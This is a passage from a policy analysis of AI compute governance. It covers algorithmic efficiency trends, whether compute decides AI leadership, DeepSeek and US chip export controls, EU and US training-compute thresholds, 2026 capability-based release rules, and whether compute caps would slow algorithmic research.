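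These figures show when a year-long run could begin, so the finished model would arrive up to a year later. They assume the owner has the best methods available, progress continues at a steady rate, and the chips do not improve.

All of these rates are uncertain. The 60-fold figure is an average with subjective weights, and the median of the same data is 16-fold. MIRI's own forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 200-fold. If progress continued at a rate within that interval, the sixteen chips would need between about 14 months and nine years. Ho, Denain and colleagues also estimated the rate directly from individual models, without their usual equation, and got results from twofold to 400-fold a year, but they considered that method quite unreliable.

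Scale dependence makes it even harder to apply any of these rates to small clusters. Forethought infers that a fixed cap on training would last longer than the usual threefold rate implies, which would also weaken the case for restricting research. But a year on sixteen H100s provides 200,000 times the 10^18 FLOP behind the 1.9-fold rate, which is about the level that Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models in 2025. At that level, their estimates imply a total gain of 21,400-fold, or about 3.5-fold a year over Forethought's eight years. Scale dependence therefore gives little reason to expect a ten-year wait for this cluster.

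The wait could also be longer. The slow rate depends heavily on the starting date. Gundlach and colleagues measure gains from 2012, and spreading their 155-fold improvement over those 13 years gives only 1.5-fold a year, or a 16-year wait for the sixteen chips. Progress could also be much slower if nobody finds another advance as large as the transformer.

Memory could also be an obstacle. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, and sixteen H100s have a combined 1.3 terabytes or so of fast memory. Training needs several times more memory than the weights alone, so the owner would have to train a smaller model or accept long delays while data moved in and out of slower storage. The calculation is best read as a range, from about 18 months to a decade or more.

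### Does compute still decide who leads?

The relative case requires that compute, rather than secret methods, determines who has the best models. If a rival could take the lead with a clever algorithm and a modest number of chips, controlling chips would not preserve anyone's advantage. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tested this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* with data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

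They compared scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Scores cannot go above 100 per cent, so they used log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between a model's score and the remaining distance to 100. They then fitted this equation:

log-odds of score = constant + β × log10(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term measures progress that all developers share. The developer term measures whether a company consistently gets more from its compute than others do, and the remainder covers whatever is particular to one model. The estimate for β was 0.79, so ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. Models from the last period scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than those from the first at equal compute. Dividing 0.69 by β gives the equivalent difference in powers of ten of compute, so matching a late-2024 model in early 2023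 would have taken 10^(0.69 / 0.79), or about 7.5, times as much compute.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to compute. The leading model in their first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and in their last it was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which they estimate used almost 5,000 times as much compute. Performance rose by 2.5 in log-odds between the two models. Extra compute contributed 2.9, enough to account for the whole improvement by itself. Shared progress added 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta added 0.3, while GPT-4.5 lost 1.3 because it used its compute less efficiently than the equation predicted.

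Compute explains much less further down the range. Across all 809 models, it accounted for 32 per cent of the differences in score, while compute, release date and developer together left 47 per cent unexplained. The most efficient developers needed up to 61 times less compute than small developers for the same result. Even within a single company, after allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th.

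These differences let much smaller models reach the same capabilities. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a low score of 15 per cent, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold over the period. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. This is the access effect, but part of it depends on compute that the figures leave out. The smallest model from a major developer to reach that score was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, made by cutting down a larger model and then using distillation. Its figure excludes the larger model's compute, so someone without access to such a model could not repeat the result with that little compute.

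Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead in AI without superior access to compute. Their evidence supports this for the period they studied, but it is weaker than one might expect from 809 models. Of those models, 770 derive from 211 base models, so many share a training run. The frontier comparison uses two models, and developers had not disclosed the compute behind the largest ones. The figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is an outside estimate and looks high. If the true figure were ten times lower and β stayed the same, compute would contribute 2.1 to the improvement instead of 2.9, still three times as much as shared progress. Removing all the models with such estimates also left the general result unchanged.

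The larger problem is that the data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models. When the researchers added the ten excluded models, compute remained the main driver of progress at the frontier but explained less of it. They also relied mainly on one test, though a second, of difficult mathematics, gave a similar overall picture with larger differences in efficiency. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have become more important since March 2025, and both also use compute, so a large stock of chips remains an advantage. But the size of the main training run is now a less reliable guide to who has that advantage.

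### What DeepSeek showed about chip export controls

American export controls are the main real-world test of the relative case. In December 2024, two years after the controls began, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that came close to leading American models on many tests. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent, largely because investors took DeepSeek's low reported cost to mean that AI developers would need far fewer chips.

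DeepSeek reduced the computing power and memory that V3 needed in several ways. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, but it uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. Its engineers did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers, which chips process faster. They also compressed the working memory that the model keeps of earlier text, so it needs less memory to run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that training took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had altered to comply with the American rules. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse, took 30.84 million hours on H100s, about 11 times as many.

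These figures are plausible, though some observers doubted them. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's published design and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported number. DeepSeek had therefore found a better design that still followed the usual scaling laws.

The widely reported cost of $5.576 million is the number of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek states in its report that this excludes earlier research and the experiments that led to the final design. It also excludes R1's additional training. The final run used 2,048 chips, but outside analysts reported that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the same generation, worth around $1 billion. If they are right, the final run used about 4 per cent of those chips.

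Supporters of export controls did not think this weakened their case. Days after R1's release, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that training costs were already falling about fourfold a year. He argued that because V3 was also somewhat worse than American models from the year before, a cost about eight times lower than theirs fit the trend. He added that when training gets cheaper, developers spend as much or more to build better models, because a more capable model is worth so much. On this view, DeepSeek's methods would soon also help American companies, which had more chips.

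Amodei also argued that the controls were never meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. He expected AI that surpasses almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips, and to arrive most probably in 2026 or 2027. He argued that a country might hide $1 billion of chip purchases but would struggle to hide $100 billion. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek and benefits if Chinese developers have fewer chips. His argument about costs has some independent support. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute about 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, the lowest figure among the ten major developers they studied. The estimate is imprecise and covers all of DeepSeek's models, not just V3.

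Critics of the controls pointed to what DeepSeek had built despite them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), from a team at the University of Chicago, argues that DeepSeek's V3 shows export controls cannot completely prevent the countries they target from developing models near the frontier. Josephson, who worked on that paper, expects hardware controls to slow progress without stopping it (*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, 2025). The University of Chicago paper also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, who said money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Supporters of the controls can cite this remark too, since it suggests that the controls were having an effect.

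The two sides disagree more about what the controls should achieve than about the facts. V3 is strong evidence against using them to deny China any given level of capability. About 2,000 chips were enough to train a model close to the frontier, and no export regime is likely to stop a large country from obtaining that many. But V3 is weak evidence about whether China could match the United States if each side used all the compute it could get. It is also a poor test of strict controls, because DeepSeek probably bought its H800s before October 2023, when American companies could still legally sell them to China.

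### Export controls in 2026

Since then, the US has both tightened and loosened its controls. In April 2025 it halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, then allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In January 2026 it went further. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, began reviewing applications to sell the much more powerful H200 to China case by case instead of normally refusing them (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Among other conditions, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the manufacturer ships to customers in the United States.

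Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). That may be changing. Kessler has since pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

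Over the same period, BIS has tried to close a gap in the controls that lets Chinese companies rent chips in data centres abroad instead of importing them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also adds licence requirements for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Its stated purpose, quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models with American chips.

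The remote-access rule fits the relative case well, since a lead in compute depends on who uses the chips, wherever they are. The H200 policy fits it poorly, since China would receive one H200 for every two that went to American customers if Nvidia sold up to the ceiling. Algorithmic progress that both countries share doesn't change the ratio between their compute, but large chip sales to China would shrink the American lead.

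## Do compute thresholds in law still pick out the most dangerous models?

Export controls govern who can buy chips, while a training compute threshold places legal duties on any developer who uses more than a set amount of compute on one model. The officials who chose the current thresholds wanted to single out a small group of highly capable models. By late 2026 the European threshold probably covers dozens of models, yet at least one that matched the leading models of its time fell below it.

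### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models. The lower tier mainly involves documentation and copyright rules. It covers models that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can produce language or turn text into images or video. That figure comes from guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the drafts by the law firm Orrick, shows that the Commission had first proposed 10^22.

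The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in it. The official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still had that threshold in late July 2026, after the EU had amended other parts of the Act. The developer of a model in this tier must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

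The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

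The Commission can make exceptions to the 10^25 threshold in both directions. A developer can offer evidence about a model's capabilities to show that it poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Under Article 52, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, the Commission can reject arguments it finds unconvincing. It can also put a model that falls below the threshold in the upper tier because of its capabilities or impact.

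In the United States, the compute thresholds in force or about to take effect are in state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

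President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a federal compute threshold, requiring developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, within hours of taking office, as Loesel (2026) recounts in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*.

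California and the EU both count compute used after the main training run towards the total. California's law includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Recital 111 of the EU Act, part of its explanatory preamble, lists pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text written by another model). Someone who modifies another company's model can also become responsible for it. Under draft EU guidelines described by Pinsent Masons, this would happen in the upper tier if the modification used more than a third of 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office knew of no modification that large.

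### A cheap filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend using these numbers to pick out the few models that deserve a regulator's attention. Compute suits this purpose because a developer can calculate it from the model's design and the amount of data before training starts, early enough to put security in place. A cloud company can also check the figure without seeing the model or its training data.

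Compute is also hard to game. A developer can adjust a model to score lower on a particular test without making it much less useful, but training with less compute and the same algorithms makes the model worse. Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for the final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26.

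They accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to lower loss, lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but these relationships are only approximate. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. They therefore want a threshold to trigger notification, testing and risk assessment, and the results to determine which safeguards a developer must keep. EU law already treats very large online platforms this way. A platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks it creates, although its size does not prove it is harmful.

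Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, was much more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so a threshold fixed in advance is likely to miss the most dangerous models. Scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict particular abilities, and small models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two before. She recommended thresholds that change as the field does, and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

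Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks how limited a role thresholds should have. A threshold that only filters models for a closer look does not need to measure risk, so their reply is a good answer to the complaint that compute cannot measure it. The reply is weaker against the complaint that dangerous models will fall below the threshold, because those models never get the closer look that is supposed to correct the filter's mistakes.

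The results of Mertens and colleagues partly support both sides. Compute explained most of performance at the frontier, so a high threshold should still catch most of the leading models. Below the frontier, compute predicts a model's capabilities much less well.

### How capable models fall below the line

The simplest way for a dangerous model to fall below a legal threshold is for its training to need less compute. At the threefold yearly rate used earlier, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train at the end of 2023 would take one twenty-seventh as much at the end of 2026.

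Whether this is a failure depends on what the law is for. The EU Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, and Heim and Koessler take this to mean the most advanced at any given time. On that reading, the upper tier is no longer meant to cover models that reach 2023 capabilities with less compute. But if those capabilities were dangerous in 2023, they still are, and many more developers can now build models that have them without notifying anyone.

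Officials could periodically revise the threshold as pretraining requires less compute. Epoch AI, in an essay written with contributors to Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, says other changes in how developers build models are the harder problem. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, so pretraining compute was a fair guide to a model's capabilities. Developers now get large gains from other kinds of work, some of which no threshold counts.

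The clearest example is reasoning training, in which a model practises working through problems at length. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions and from 50 to 95 per cent on difficult mathematics problems. The reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and Epoch AI thinks the same amount of extra pretraining would have changed the scores very little. OpenAI has not published these compute figures. Training also does not account for the whole gain, because o1 uses more compute to answer each question.

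Counting only total compute hides this kind of improvement. If a model uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP in pretraining and reasoning training adds 10 per cent, the total is 9.9 × 10^24, which is still below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The law counts compute for reasoning training the same as any other compute, although it may have improved the model's abilities more than several times as much compute did late in pretraining.

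DeepSeek's R1, which performed about as well as o1, shows that this can happen near the frontier. V3, the model R1 was built on, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, based on its reported chip-hours and the chip speed assumed earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, used about a fifth of V3's pretraining compute. That training raised R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 per cent. If R1 needed a similar amount, its total was about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just over a third of the EU threshold.

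Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only pretraining compute. They estimated that later improvements could be worth a five- to 20-fold increase in training compute while usually using only about 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, and that measuring every fine-tuned version would be impractical. They suggested setting the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements. This advice made sense when later training used little compute, but Epoch AI found that the compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, fast enough to overtake pretraining soon. That pace could not continue for long, because two tenfold increases would take reasoning training from a tenth of pretraining compute to ten times as much, but the growth was already enough to make a count of pretraining alone misleading.

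Users can improve a model after its training compute has been counted, by paying for longer reasoning at inference or by connecting the model to a web browser and programming tools. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which makes an existing Claude model much better at software work without further training. One model can therefore be harmless in a plain chat window and dangerous with a large budget and the right tools, with the same training compute in both cases.

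Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger "teacher", also leaves compute uncounted, because laws usually count only the small model's own training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with about 3 per cent of the compute the teacher had needed. Compute used to train reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning, goes uncounted too. Even the EU's rule on synthetic data misses some compute, because developers now use models to design practice environments and to select and improve existing data.

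### Moving the number

Most pressure to change the EU's threshold has been to raise it. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, proposed 10^26 FLOP with regular reviews. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and names algorithmic improvements as one reason, but it sets no formula or timetable. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update.

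The same argument is under way in Washington over a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that also sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objects that leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times as much. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) summarises his argument that smaller companies would bear costs that rich laboratories can easily absorb. Raising the threshold would answer this objection and keep the regulator's workload small, but it would also exempt more models that reach a given dangerous level of capability, including any future equivalent of R1.

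Lowering the threshold catches those models but also brings in many others. Suppose lawmakers choose 10^25 FLOP because models trained with that much compute, using the methods of the day, can do something dangerous. Three years later, developers release 200 models trained with at least 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. One in ten uses the best methods, which are 27 times as efficient as the original ones. Half use methods five times as efficient, and the rest still use the original methods.

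Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its effective compute reaches 10^25 FLOP. Reaching that level takes 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP of actual compute with the best methods, 2 × 10^24 with middling methods and 10^25 with the original methods. Suppose also that, of 200 models, 20 used more than 10^25 FLOP of actual compute, 40 used between 2 × 10^24 and 10^25, and 140 used less than 2 × 10^24, with the same mix of methods in each group.

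| Threshold | Models covered | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 20 | 20 | 0 | 38 |
| 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 60 | 44 | 16 | 14 |
| 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 200 | 58 | 142 | 0 |

The final reduction in the threshold brings in 14 more dangerous models and 126 more harmless ones. A unit of 36 people, working in teams of three that each review four models a year, could review 48 models annually. It could easily review all the models above the original threshold, but less than a quarter of those above the lowest one.

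The proportions in the example are made up, but small training runs do cost less and are therefore more common, and developers do differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. How much the extra models matter depends on what the law demands. Heim and Koessler argue that stricter duties call for higher thresholds, so a regulator could set a low threshold for a short notification and a much higher one for a full risk assessment.

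Some dangerous models are too specialised for any general threshold to catch. The 2023 order's separate threshold for biology was meant to address this. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether it made sense, because biological design tools take about a hundred times less compute than general models, researchers know little about how the tools' abilities scale, and a threshold low enough to include them would cover a great many users.

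### Other triggers

Counting more kinds of compute would close some of the gaps that Epoch AI identifies, but nobody knows how much each kind contributes or how the kinds interact. For example, when a small model is distilled from a larger one, it is unclear how much of the larger model's training compute should count toward the small model's total. Counting all of it would make any model distilled from a 10^27 FLOP system exceed the threshold, however weak that model was, while counting none of it would leave out much of what made the small model capable.

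Capability tests measure what regulators care about more directly than compute does. Heim and Koessler would use compute to identify which models to test, and Anthropic's draft bill has a similar structure. Politico obtained a copy, and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. But testers need a finished or nearly finished model, so tests cannot show in advance which training runs need protection against theft. Good tests are also expensive, go out of date as models improve, and can miss abilities that appear only with better tools or further training.

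Lawmakers can also set thresholds for developers instead of models, which Epoch AI suggests as a way to avoid disputes about what counts as training compute. California partly does this by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. A company-wide duty can cover distilled models, reward models and systems that the company uses only internally. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded laboratory with nothing yet to sell would avoid the heavier duties, as would a small team that trained a dangerous model cheaply. A threshold based on research spending would cover the laboratory but still miss the small team.

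### American access rules in 2026

The US government moved towards a trigger based on capability in 2026, after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to Reddy (2026), in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order's third section directs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capability. Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for the government's framework. The order explicitly states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

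Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models from everyone, and they returned on 1 July. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a general release on 8 July, according to a report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

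Observers with different politics consider this a licensing system in practice. The left-leaning Center for American Progress objects that the president has taken control of model releases without clear authority from Congress. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation, calls the programme an involuntary system of advance approval.

The approach has an advantage for choosing which models to examine, because it depends on what a model can do. A distilled model, or one that was cheap to train, could qualify if it had strong hacking skills, while a large but harmless model need not. But the approach covers only the dangers the benchmark tests, and the order's benchmark is about cyberattacks, not biology or loss of control.

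It also gives up the predictability that Heim and Koessler value in compute. A developer can estimate the FLOP of a planned run before buying the chips, but cannot check a planned model against a secret test. The administration had still not published its framework by mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

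## Would limiting compute also slow algorithmic research?

Researchers need compute to discover better methods as well as to use them. They test an idea by training models with and without it, and many ideas fail. The calculations so far assume that limiting compute wouldn't change the pace of algorithmic progress. If a limit did slow progress, caps and thresholds would stay effective for longer. How much progress would slow depends on how large the experiments need to be, and on whether more researchers, human or artificial, could make up for running fewer of them.

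### What past methods cost to develop

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers used to develop the methods behind two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. He listed 36 pretraining innovations that the models' developers had adopted, rather than those that other papers cited most. For each one, he estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the original paper.

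He also recorded the speed of the hardware, because some methods need many chips but very little computation. A new way of dividing a training run among thousands of chips gives mathematically the same result as the old way, so engineers only need to run it briefly to see whether it is faster. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of FLOP. The examples below give hardware speed in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined speed.

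| Method | Year | Compute for experiments | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP | 0.08 |
| ZeRO, which splits the memory that training needs among many chips | 2019 | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention, which moves less data around inside the chip | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP | Not available |
| FP8-LM, which trains with less precise numbers | 2023 | 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP | 16 |
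| Multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP | Not available |

Barnett then counted how many innovations would have been possible under various compute limits. A cap at the amount OpenAI used to train its 2019 language model, GPT-2, would still have allowed about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s per user. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also expects American export controls to have little effect on algorithmic progress in rival countries, which probably already have enough chips for this kind of research.

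However, the compute requirements are rising fast. Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the FLOP used grew 2.53-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware speed grew 2.14-fold a year. The computing speed a dollar could buy grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the growth.

The "about half" figure depends heavily on older methods. A cap of 10^21 FLOP, a little below GPT-2's level, would have allowed 18 of the 36 innovations, including 15 of the 22 from before 2023 but only three of the 14 from 2023 and 2024. All three are ways of spreading work over many chips. The least compute-intensive innovation of 2024 took 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP. The hardware result is even less informative about recent research, because Barnett has no hardware figure for 13 of the innovations, including all eight from 2024.

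If the trends continue to 2028, he expects the median innovation to need about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. The sixteen H100s in the earlier treaty example could have supplied the FLOP for 35 of the 36 past innovations within a year, although six of those used at least 50 H100-equivalents at once. The same sixteen chips would need about five years to supply the FLOP for the median 2028 innovation. But 10^24 FLOP is 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train frontier models in 2025, so a cap near the frontier would not restrict most such experiments.

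All of these figures are underestimates, because papers mainly describe experiments that worked and the totals leave out failures and early exploration. Denain and Wu, of Epoch AI, drew on new evidence from the stock-market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. They describe a model's final training run as the last step in a long and expensive search that includes experiments at several sizes and models that the company never releases. The totals also leave out later validation. A method that helps a small model may not help a large one, so researchers have to test it again at scale, and they often report those tests in other papers.

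The list also omits any innovations that closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have kept secret. Only four of its 36 innovations concern data or tokens, although Epoch AI suggests that better data may account for most of the progress in AI software.

On the other hand, researchers who had plenty of compute probably used more than they needed. Under a cap, they would run smaller experiments, abandon unpromising ones sooner and perhaps turn to methods that suit small models. They could also spread their experiments over more time. Under one cap that Barnett considers, 10^21 FLOP a month, a team that spread its experiments over a year could have covered 25 of the 36 innovations instead of 18.

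### Methods that prove themselves only at scale

Validation at scale matters most for methods whose benefits grow with the size of the run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, a University of Chicago paper, calls these methods "compute-dependent" (roughly the same as scale-dependent) and contrasts them with methods that help at every scale. Using published results, it estimates compute-equivalent gains of 20- to 50-fold for the transformer and 7- to 11-fold for mixture-of-experts, and classes both as compute-dependent. It estimates gains of only about 1.7-fold each for two methods it classes as helping at every scale: layer normalisation, which keeps a network's internal numbers in range, and rotary position embedding, a way of representing word order.

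The mixture-of-experts estimate is far above the twofold limit that Gundlach and colleagues found. The estimate's upper end comes from comparing DeepSeek's V3 with Llama 3.1, two models that differ in many other ways.

The team also trained small language models, with about 50 million and 110 million weights, using different methods and stopping each run after 50,000 steps. In the smaller model, layer normalisation multiplied training efficiency by 1.84 and rotary embedding by 1.87. Two methods that the team expected to need scale made training less efficient. The multiplier was 0.52 for sparse attention, in which the model compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, and 0.67 for multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing some of the model's internal data. In the larger model, both methods left efficiency nearly unchanged, at 0.96 and 0.93.

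This is the expected pattern, but the evidence is weak. Neither method passed the break-even point, the larger model is only about twice the size of the smaller one, and the team did not test mixture-of-experts. Some of the numbers also conflict. In the larger model, sparse attention and multi-query attention both reached a lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's definition should mean a gain of at least 1.

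The methods that supposedly help at every scale may not help equally. Layer normalisation, rotary embedding and FlashAttention together gave a 3.5-fold gain in the smaller model but only a 1.8-fold gain in the larger one. If that decline is real, the benefit of these methods also depends on scale, but it shrinks rather than grows as models get larger.

Researchers may be able to discover a method at small scale even if it needs large scale to reach its full value. The transformer is the leading example of a scale-dependent method, yet its inventors developed it with 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Forethought cites an extrapolation from Gundlach and colleagues' results that puts the transformer's gain over the LSTM at about 91-fold even at the scale of the original experiments. Other methods are easier to miss. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, introduced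 in 2019. Its benefits became obvious only years later because the models of the time were too small to run short of memory.

Josephson nevertheless argues that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that they account for perhaps 99 per cent of the total gain. According to Josephson, Tom Davidson objected in 2025 that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that progress had not slowed even though fewer runs worldwide were near the frontier in size. Josephson replied that leading companies now call an experiment "small" when it uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many scale-dependent effects. His reply is plausible for recent work, and the rising costs in Barnett's list support it, but it fits the transformer poorly.

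*Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes a 2025 interview in which Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described how companies combine the two kinds of experiment. Researchers try many ideas on small models, test the successful ones at medium scale, and put those that still work into larger experiments. Under a cap, researchers could still invent and screen ideas, but they could not confirm which ones work in models above the cap. If nobody may train such models, though, developers need only methods that work below the cap, and they can test those in full.

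Export controls are different because they leave some developers short of chips while others keep advancing the frontier. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined, and that developers with less compute find it harder to run experiments. The Chicago team adds that companies with more compute can also search more widely for methods that work at every scale. So Barnett may be right that rival countries have enough chips to keep innovating. Their companies can also adopt whatever others publish, but they may still find fewer of the most valuable methods themselves.

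### Capping training or suppressing research

Forethought concludes from scale dependence that governments have less need to restrict research if they cap the size of training runs, and that restricting research will achieve less if they let training runs grow.

One proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP and prohibit some algorithmic research, on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Forethought replies that this rate comes from a period when training runs were growing, and that a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP would have seen it fall only 1.9-fold a year, the rate used earlier. Nearly all of that slower progress came from the switch from the LSTM to the transformer.

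The opposite case is a plan called AI 2040, which would let the largest runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought expects the attempt to slow algorithmic progress to fail. As runs grow, scale-dependent methods gain such a large advantage that researchers need little skill to notice it. If nobody had discovered the transformer before 2026, even a badly built one might now beat an LSTM 100-fold, compared with 1,000-fold for a well-built one. Larger runs would also open up methods that nobody has had reason to try.

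The case for relying on a cap has several weaknesses. An average rate is a poor guide when progress consists of one enormous jump and many small steps, so a cap might work for years and then fail soon after a single discovery. Forethought itself points out that if different methods become available at different scales, past progress is weaker evidence of how many large discoveries remain. A wholly new approach to building AI could also depend on scale quite differently.

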